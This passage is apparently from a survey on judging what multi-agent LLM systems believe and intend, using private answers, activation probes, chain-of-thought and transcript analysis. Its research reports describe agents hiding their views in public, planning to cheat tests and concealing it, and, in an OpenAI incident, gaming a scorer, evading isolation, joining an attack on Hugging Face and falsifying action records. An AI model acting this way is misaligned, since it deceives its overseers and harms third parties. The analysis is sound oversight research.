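In one discussion, agents debated where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The true answer is Amsterdam, but the adversaries argued for Orchies. An agent named Grace privately answered "Orchies" both before and after the second round. In the chat, she only remarked that many participants remembered Amsterdam and asked what might explain the difference. Someone who read only her message might easily think she doubted that the answer was Orchies.

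Multiplying the shares in the table shows that agents hedged or stayed silent while privately giving a false answer in about 30% of all exposed turns, and while privately giving a true one in about 17%. With three adversaries present, an evasive message is therefore weak evidence that the agent would give the false answer if asked privately.

An agent may speak, hear a later speaker and then change its answer, so its private answer after the round may not match what it believed when it spoke. To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues looked at agents that spoke first in a round, using their private answers from before the round, and at agents that spoke last, using their answers from after it. Among agents with false private answers, 56% of the first speakers' messages and 54% of the last speakers' messages hedged or ignored the claim, nearly the same as the overall share.

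The message may also influence the private answer. Huang and colleagues looked at first speakers who had privately given the true answer before the round. Of those who then corrected the false claim in the chat, 1.8% privately gave the false answer after the round, compared with 27.8% of those who endorsed it. The agents who endorsed it may have been wavering already, and Huang and colleagues accept that only a controlled intervention could show that the endorsement caused the switch. Still, an engineer who finds a false private answer after a false message shouldn't assume that the belief came before the message.

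### Good decisions that change after other agents comment

Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, report a mismatch in the other direction. They wrote 480 scenarios about decisions in areas such as hiring and content moderation. In each, an agent has to let a case proceed, block it or defer it for review. One decision is correct, and a plausible wrong one serves as the "phantom target". Four copies of a model decide each case under five conditions:

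| Condition | What the agents receive besides the case |
|---|---|
| private | nothing |
| observed public | vague comments that seem to favour the wrong decision |
| informed | the same comments, plus the other agents' private decisions |
| neutral public | comments that favour no decision |
| explicit vote | a statement that most of the other agents support the wrong decision |

In the observed-public condition, each agent also estimates what the others privately believe. One of the two main measures, the private-public gap, is the share of correct decisions in the private condition minus the share in the observed-public condition. The other, the error about others' beliefs, is the share of agents whose estimate differs from what most of the other three had decided in private.

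In one content-moderation scenario, all four copies of Qwen-2.5-32B correctly deferred in private. After reading the comments, all four chose to proceed and estimated that the others privately favoured proceeding. The gap (4/4 − 0/4) and the error (4/4) are both 1, the worst possible value.

The error is less obvious in a mixed group. Suppose that two of the agents, A1 and A2, had chosen to proceed in private, and nothing else changed:

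| Agent | Private decision | Majority of the other three | Estimate | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | proceed | defer | proceed | yes |
| A2 | proceed | defer | proceed | yes |
| A3 | defer | proceed | proceed | no |
| A4 | defer | proceed | proceed | no |

All the agents gave the same estimate, but the error is now 2/4 = 0.5 because each agent has a different set of three colleagues. The gap is 2/4 − 0/4 = 0.5.

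Across the nine models, the gap ranged from 12.7 percentage points for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 47.8 for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose accuracy fell from 77.0% to 29.2%. The error about others' beliefs ranged from 55.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 77.1% for Gemini-3.5-Flash, which had a gap of only 16.4 points. The model with the largest gap thus had the smallest error, which doesn't support the explanation that the agents chose wrongly because they thought the others wanted them to. Sheshanarayana and colleagues say that their totals cannot establish whether mistaken estimates drove the decisions.

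Showing agents the others' private decisions corrected between 62% and 100% of the decisions that had gone from right to wrong, depending on the model. This does not establish the cause either, because most of the private decisions were correct and so gave the agents good evidence about the case itself.

The word "public" also overstates what the experiment tests. Sheshanarayana and colleagues wrote the comments in advance, and they prompted the agent for a "public decision" without saying that anyone would read it. The gap therefore measures how an agent's decision changes after it reads some comments. An agent that found the comments convincing would produce the same gap as one that disagreed with them but went along. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would have to ask for another private decision after the comments, and none of the five conditions includes one.

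### Off-the-record answers in debates

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) changed the audience while keeping the information the same. Two copies of a model debated for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. On each turn, an agent first made a statement that the prompt described as confidential, and then a public one. It made both in response to the same conversation, but only the public statement was added to that conversation. Each statement began with a label for the agent's position, which made the two easy to compare.

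In some of the 750 debates, the prompt gave the first agent a reason to agree with the second, such as a past favour or a future evaluation. In those debates, the first agent's confidential and public positions differed in 39.9% of turns, compared with 2.8% when the prompt gave no such reason. The second agent, which was under no pressure to agree, changed position between the two statements in only 0.6% of turns. The first agent's rate varied widely by model. When the reason was a past favour or similar history, it was 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

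Some confidential statements included a motive. In a debate about a promotion, an agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum" and to honour its sponsor's influence, although it still found the evidence insufficient. The prompt had described these relationships, so the model may have composed a reason that suited the role, even though the statement looks like the explanation an engineer would want. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues explicitly decline to treat off-the-record answers as privileged access to a model's beliefs or intentions.

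### Why the mismatches run in opposite directions

A fourth study shows that the results of such comparisons depend heavily on where the private view comes from. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) put 20 agents in a discussion of a policy and told 16 of them in the prompt that they privately opposed it. These agents confirmed their opposition when asked confidentially before the discussion. Across eight models, between 64% and 94% of them then failed to oppose the policy in public. The prompt also described apparent support for the policy and told the agents to fit in, but with neither in the prompt, the rates were still between 52% and 92%.

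| Study | When the private view is recorded | Usual mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | after each round, with recent discussion in the prompt | false in private, evasive in public |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | before the agent reads any comments | right in private, wrong afterwards |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | just before each public statement | disagrees in private, agrees in public |
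| YS | before the discussion, after the prompt has assigned it | opposes in private, does not oppose in public |

Timing accounts for part of the difference. If a researcher records an agent's private answer before a discussion and the discussion changes the agent's mind, the recorded answer still shows the old view. Huang and colleagues ask for the private answer repeatedly, so they can observe it changing.

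The agents also faced different kinds of pressure. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues penalized disagreement, which gives an agent a reason to hide its view but not to change it. The adversaries in the chatroom kept repeating a factual claim. Huang and colleagues compare this with research on people, in which majorities mostly produce public agreement and persistent minorities mostly shift private judgement. The adversaries were three of the ten agents, so they were a minority at least until the benign agents began to repeat the claim.

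The scoring also differs, since YS counts a neutral statement as conformity, while Huang and colleagues count only clear support as endorsement. Under YS's rule, agents in the chatroom that privately gave the true answer but hedged or kept quiet would also count as conforming, which would raise the conformity rate there from 2.3% to about 38%. The chatroom made evasion easy because no agent had to state an answer, whereas Sheshanarayana and colleagues required a decision every time.

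None of the studies varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. If r4's private and public answers differ, an engineer needs to know when and how r4 was asked before concluding that it was hiding something.

### Is a private answer a belief?

Huang and colleagues' standard question tells agents to answer from "your knowledge and what was discussed". An agent that replied "Orchies" might therefore only have been summarising the chat. It might also have been staying consistent with its own earlier messages, which the prompt marked as its own. Huang and colleagues tested both possibilities by going back to saved conversations with three adversaries and asking the same agents again in different words:

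| What the question asked for | Agents that gave the false answer at the end |
|---|---|
| an answer based on knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| the answer the agent itself believes | 53.1% |
| the same, with the agent's own messages made anonymous | 53.9% |
| the answer the group settled on | 61.5% |

When asked what they themselves believed, agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true answer in 9.1% of cases. They could tell this question from one about the group's conclusion, since 13.7% of the agents that said the group had settled on the false answer gave the true one as their own. Most false answers were therefore more than a report of the discussion. Hiding who had written what made almost no difference.

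For some models, though, the wording of the question mattered. Asking for the agent's own belief reduced Gemma's false answers from 69.8% to 54.8%, but barely changed Mistral's, which went from 66.4% to 66.9%. The result for a particular Gemma agent would often depend on which question was used. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on 87.5% of a sample of private answers, and correcting for the disagreements lowers the main figure from 60.5% to 57.8%. Huang and colleagues also warn that the judge may have missed implicit endorsements in the chat, which would make the difference between private and public look too large.

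All these checks compare one answer with another. They can show that an answer is stable, but a stable answer may still be a product of the prompt. YS's agents are an extreme case. Their prompt states what they privately believe, and they are then asked what they truly think and promised that nobody else will see the reply. A reply that matches the stated belief shows that the model has processed its instructions. A promise of secrecy is also text in the prompt, and a model may respond to it by writing what a person in that role would say when alone.

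If r2 asks r1, a BDI agent, whether c3 is blocked, r1 answers from the same belief-base entry that its warning plan tests, so that entry also helps to produce the warning message. For a language-model agent, the private question starts a separate run of the model, and the run that writes the public message never receives the reply. Both runs use the same model and mostly the same conversation, so one can help to predict the other. But these experiments don't show that whatever made Grace's model answer "Orchies" in private also made it write an evasive message.

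Private answers are still useful because they show what an agent would say if asked directly, which matters if a system ends by collecting the agents' answers. A private answer is stronger evidence of a belief if the agent gives it at different times and when the question is worded differently. Even then, it does not show why the agent sent a particular message.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

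Another approach is to skip the questions and examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, wanted to know whether agents that give in to a majority have changed their minds. They looked for a premise that nobody in the conversation had stated. Their method works like this:

1. An agent completes a sentence such as "The capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is", and answers Madrid.
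2. Three scripted agents all say Rome.
3. The agent completes the sentence again. If it now says Rome, it has given in.
4. At the point where this second answer begins, a program checks whether the model's intermediate layers represent Spain.

For the last step, Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which translates a layer's activations into words by estimating how they would affect the model's output. They recorded how often Spain was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens (words or pieces of words) and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated country. A score of 0 means Spain appeared no more often than the unrelated country, and a score of 1 means Spain always appeared and the other country never did. Capitals are a simple example, but agents hardly ever gave in on them, and most of the results come from questions about people's birthplaces and universities.

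| Model | Agents that gave in | Score for those agents | Score with the agent's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which agents could not see their first answers. Hiding these answers also changed how often the agents gave in, most of all for Qwen3.5-4B, whose rate rose from 8% to 89%.

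The scores show that many agents represented the original premise while stating the majority's answer, but the scores depend on a generous threshold. If only the ten highest-ranked tokens count, the score in the main experiment falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models.

It's also unclear whether representing Spain amounts to disagreeing with the majority. A model has to work out which country the sentence is about to complete it, and it could do so even if the other agents had convinced it that the capital was Rome. In another version of the experiment, agents heard the majority before answering for the first time. Those that gave in also represented the original premise, even though they had no earlier answer to stick to. Ni and Zou therefore describe their finding as a represented premise, not a belief.

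They also strengthened the activations associated with the premise to test whether it could still affect the answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated premise. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, a difference that may be due to chance. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. This test is more direct than any private question because it changes the model's activations and observes what the model would then say. It shows that the premise can influence the answer in one or two models, but it does not explain why the agents had given in.

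Ni and Zou first tried, without success, to read an agent's own choice directly in multiple-choice questions. To test the method, they had a coordinator tell agents to report a particular letter whatever they thought, so they knew the stated and preferred answers differed. In 1,000 cases, the method never ranked the agent's own letter first. According to Ni and Zou, studies of models that yield to a single user have found something similar, with late layers overriding or erasing the correct answer.

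The method that looks for the premise has a related weakness. When a coordinator told agents which wrong premise to state, the score for the original premise was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models. The lens found little or no trace of what these agents would otherwise have said, even though they were only following an order. A low score therefore does not show that an agent has changed its mind, though a high score is still informative. The method also works only for facts that the model reliably knows, which made up 3% to 9% of the facts in the dataset. When groups of agents debated freely, the answers Ni and Zou read from the activations in the first round were no more accurate than the answers the agents stated.

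*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens to test whether debating agents have settled on an answer before they write their reasons. The agents answer multiple-choice questions and end each response with a letter. The researchers inserted the words that introduce the final answer before an agent had written anything, then checked which letter it would choose immediately. In the three models tested, between 48.5% and 65.4% of the changes of answer caused by the debate were already fixed at this point. When agents reconsidered without seeing the others' responses, the figure was between 12.6% and 35.4%. So in about half of the changes caused by debate, the reasons an agent wrote probably did not produce the change, and they may be poor evidence of its motive.

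Developers can also give the agent an explicit belief instead of searching for one. In *Belief Engine* (2026), a separate program records how far an agent accepts the proposition under debate. It extracts the arguments from each incoming message, scores their strength from 0 to 1 and updates the record using adjustable rules. An engineer can read this record in much the same way as r1's belief base. But the language model still writes the messages, so the engineer has to check each one against the record, as with Lilobot and Cicero.

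## Reading a model's written reasoning for the motive behind a message

Many language-model agents write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before each message. Other agents normally don't see it. Suppose r4's model wrote this before telling r2 that corridor c5 was blocked:

`c5 is clear, but I want it to myself. If r2 thinks it is blocked, it will go another way. I'll report a blockage.`

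An engineer would find a belief, a goal and a plan in this passage, much as in the execution trace of a BDI agent. The passage also comes from the same run of the model as the message, whereas a private answer comes from a separate run. But the passage may be a poor account of why r4 sent the message.

### Reasons written before and after the message

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text already in the model's context. A written reason can therefore influence a message only if it is in the context before the model writes the message.

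| Stated motive | When it appears | What would show that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| chain of thought | before the message, in the same run | changing the reasoning changes the message |
| belief, desire and intention fields | in the prompt, before the message | changing one field changes the message |
| reasons given on request | after the message | removing the factor that the agent cites changes the message in a rerun |

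An engineer could test r4's chain of thought by stopping the model just before the message, editing the reasoning and letting the model continue. If r4 reports a blockage just as often after the engineer changes "I want it to myself" to "I am happy to share it", the stated goal probably did not produce the lie. The engineer has to compare many runs because a model's output varies between runs.

Deleting the whole passage is a cruder test. If r4 still lies, it did not need the written reasoning to do so, although the same motive might have influenced it internally. If r4 stops lying, the passage contributed to the lie, but perhaps through something other than the goal it mentions.

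*Who Convinced Whom?* in effect removed the written reasons, and about half of the answer changes caused by debate still occurred. However, those agents only had to pick a letter. A message that depends on several steps of planning may rely more on the written steps.

The way a developer trains a model also affects what its chain of thought can reveal. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that chains of thought would help investigators find the causes of incidents, and note that public incident databases usually leave them out. They cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that during one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought openly contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behaviour. After such training, a chain of thought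 that shows no bad motive is weak evidence that the model had none.

### Beliefs and goals supplied in the prompt

Some developers give a language model explicit fields for its beliefs, desires and intentions. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-agent*, did this for agents with "theory of mind", the ability to track what others believe and want. A model first read a conversation between people and wrote several combinations of beliefs, desires and intentions that would fit it. The program picked one at random for the speaking agent, which then produced each utterance like this:

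```
utterance = LLM(instructions; own beliefs, desires and intentions;
                conversation so far)
```

The fields look like r1's belief base, but they have less control over the agent's behavior, because nothing forces a language model to use a field in its prompt. Yang and colleagues, for example, found it hard to get agents to express personal beliefs that went against common sense. An agent whose belief field contains the statement that exercise is bad for people might still recommend a daily walk.

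To find out whether a field produced an utterance, a researcher could replace the field's content with its opposite, keep the conversation the same and compare the resulting utterances. The experiments in *ToM-agent* vary the listener instead. The listening agent keeps three guesses about the speaker's mental state, each with a level of confidence. It predicts the speaker's next utterance, compares the prediction with what the speaker says, and revises its guesses.

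Three people then compared the final guesses with the speaker's assigned fields. When GPT-4 agents tried to persuade each other, this method's precision (the share of positive judgements that are correct) was 0.55 for beliefs, compared with 0.33 for a simpler listener that kept only one guess. The simpler listener did better on intentions in conversations about emotional support, with 0.41 against 0.33. The paper puts the threshold for a match at an average score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 5, which is very lenient unless it is a misprint.

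The listener can guess wrong because it missed a belief that the utterance conveyed, or because the speaker never conveyed that belief. Changing the speaker's fields would help to tell these causes apart, because if changing a field doesn't affect the utterance, the listener can't infer that field from it.

### Asking an agent for its reasons afterwards

If r2 asks r4 why it reported a blockage, r4's model reads the conversation and writes an answer. Because the answer is written after the report, it can't have caused the report, but it may correctly identify what did. Unless the system saved r4's chain of thought and includes it in the prompt, the model has to infer the motive from much the same evidence as an outside observer. Cicero's language model had to do this when it explained an attack without receiving the planner's earlier predictions.

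Suppose r4's stated reason for warning r2 is that its camera showed crates. An engineer can test this by removing the camera report from r4's input and rerunning the model. If r4 sends the warning just as often, the camera report was probably not the reason. The engineer can also give the same conversation to a different model and ask why r4 sent the message. If both models give the same reason, r4's answer may be correct, but it provides no evidence that r4 has special access to its own motives.

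### Looking for deception in the transcript alone

Researchers can also classify what agents say without using their written reasoning. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Llama 3.2 play a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who complete tasks and try to identify the impostors. The impostors try to kill crewmates without getting caught. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the surviving players talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject.

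The study covered 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with four to eight players in each game. The agents recorded their thinking before they acted, but Milkowski and Weninger classified what the agents said in meetings. A second language model, Gemini, sorted 34,882 utterances by type of speech act:

| Type of speech act | Crewmates | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
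| directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next" | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| representatives, such as denials and reports of what a player saw | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Knowing that an utterance is a directive therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the speaker is an impostor.

Even the small difference between the roles is hard to trust, because the labels are inconsistent. Two people who labelled the same 50 utterances agreed on 72% of them. When Gemini labelled the full set three times, it gave the same label each time to only 40.9% of utterances. If Gemini had labelled 98% of utterances as directives in every run, all three runs would have agreed on at least 94% of utterances, so it must have labelled far fewer as directives in at least one run.

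Gemini also classified utterances by three forms of deception. It labelled 91.2% of the utterances in this part of the study as equivocation (vague or noncommittal statements), 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. These labels were more consistent, with 87.2% identical across three runs. Milkowski and Weninger conclude that impostors mislead mainly by being vague and rarely by stating falsehoods.

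The game's log can settle some cases, such as whether a player was in Medbay the whole time, as they claimed. A vague statement is harder to judge. "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" is misleading if the player committed a murder there, but honest if they arrived late. Equivocation was the most common label for crewmates too, although most of them had nothing to hide. Milkowski and Weninger acknowledge that a language model can produce evasive text without intending to mislead, because its training rewards answers that sound plausible and safe.

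Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion. But every ejection requires a meeting, so these games probably also had more talk. None of the forms of deception predicted who won.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, a large group of agents left records of both their messages and their reasoning. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. It had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,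 report what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 messages at random and had a model search for the step that sent each one. The model found the step for 93 messages and a likely sender for six more, so an investigator could read the reasoning that came before most messages. The names on the board were a less reliable guide to who had sent a message. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically.

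Many messages began with labels such as ASK, ANSWER or OFFER. The agents had adopted these labels themselves, and they resemble the performatives of KQML. The investigators counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and about 19,000 that were questions or requests. These types do not explain why agents with separate tasks helped one another.

The agents' chains of thought help explain their messages. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for another way to make the automated scorer pass them. They also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check. Much of what the agents asked each other to do would make little sense without this false belief.

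A model also read the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labelled their motives. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
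| helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The researchers concluded that the agents also had a general inclination to help their "peers". Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that could make their own tasks fail. Their written reasons differed. One agent called its contribution altruistic because it would have stopped running before anyone used the result. Another, asked to run a risky experiment, reasoned, "We should obey collective." An agent that thought its own task was already lost wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Someone who read only the board might have thought all of these agents were equally generous.

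The reasoning can also explain why an agent did not send a message. One agent considered keeping a discovery off the board for a while, because the weakness might get fixed if others rushed to use it.

Some evidence suggests that the agents did not write their reasoning for an audience. They wrote openly about cheating even though they expected a scorer to examine what they had done, and a scan of the transcripts found no attempts to disguise the reasoning itself. This makes the chains of thought more credible, but it does not show that the stated motives produced the messages.

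The investigators could not directly test whether an agent's written reasoning reflected its motive. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model that the investigators could not query, so they could not rerun an agent with its reasoning changed or ask it for its reasons afterwards. One researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why the agents helped each other, but the investigation did not cover training. An agent could have written that helping was altruistic when it would have helped anyway because of its training.

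In Ezell and colleagues' framework, such training would be a system factor, the impossible tasks would be a contextual factor, and the false belief about the scorer would be a cognitive error. A chain of thought can show the false belief directly, but it is poor evidence of how the developer trained the model.

The records covered only slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board, and in at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded details of actions in small tests. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only thirty raw excerpts from the chains of thought. The researchers paraphrased the others and marked the parts they were unsure about, so outside readers often cannot check an agent's exact words.

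The greatest uncertainty comes from relying on a model to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 of computing credit. Sol produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of its work. They found errors that had gone unnoticed for some time, and an early scan for deception missed the falsified actions entirely. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was analysing, which could make that agent's motives look better than they were.

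Sol also had a possible conflict of interest, since about 5% of the agents involved ran on the same model. The investigators did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but nobody could have read this much in six days without a model's help.

Findings that something was rare are therefore especially uncertain. Sol found between three and six cases of agents considering whether to alert humans and none of an agent trying to do so, but it may have missed some.

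### Messages that leave out the reasoning

Reasoning is expensive when agents send it to each other, because every later agent has to process it again. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, propose a protocol, PACT, that cuts each message down to an action, the state that supports it and a result. r1's warning could look like this:

```
ACTION:  r2 should avoid c3
STATE:   r3 reported a blockage; r2 uses c3
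RESULT:  c3 is blocked
```

This contains more of r1's reasons than `tell blocked(c3)` does, since it includes r3's report. It still leaves out the parcel, the broken sign and any doubts r1 had. A language-model agent in r1's place might also list evidence that played no part in its decision.

In experiments with three sizes of Qwen3, PACT used 38.7% fewer tokens on average than other methods, usually with similar or better results. One task split the evidence for a question between two agents. Removing the state from their messages lowered the score from 69.9 to 65.2, and removing the action lowered it to 64.9, so the agents made some use of the reasons they received.

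The protocol also provides a rough test of whether an agent needs its own earlier reasoning. In SWE-agent, a single-agent program for repairing software, PACT deleted the agent's earlier prose before each new step and kept a short summary, the commands and their results. The agent solved 121 of 500 problems instead of 128, with half the input. In OpenHands, a similar program, the agent solved 115 instead of 97. Most of the deleted prose was apparently unnecessary for later steps, although the summaries may have preserved the parts that mattered.

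Reasoning that PACT keeps out of the shared history cannot have influenced other agents, which makes their messages easier to explain. It may still have influenced the sender's message, so a developer who wants to explain that message later has to save the reasoning before PACT removes it.

Other researchers replace the words with internal vectors, which are lists of numbers from a model's computation. One model passes these vectors to another, which uses them in its processing. Huang and colleagues cite two examples from 2025, Ramesh and Li's *Communicating activations between language model agents* and Zou and colleagues' *Latent collaboration in multi-agent systems*.

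A vector has no performative and no stated content that an observer could compare with the sender's beliefs. Engineers could try to translate it with the methods for reading activations, which have had limited success so far, or change it and observe what the receiver does. If r4 sent r2 a vector that kept r2 out of c5, the log could contain every number they exchanged but no claim about c5 that r2 could check.
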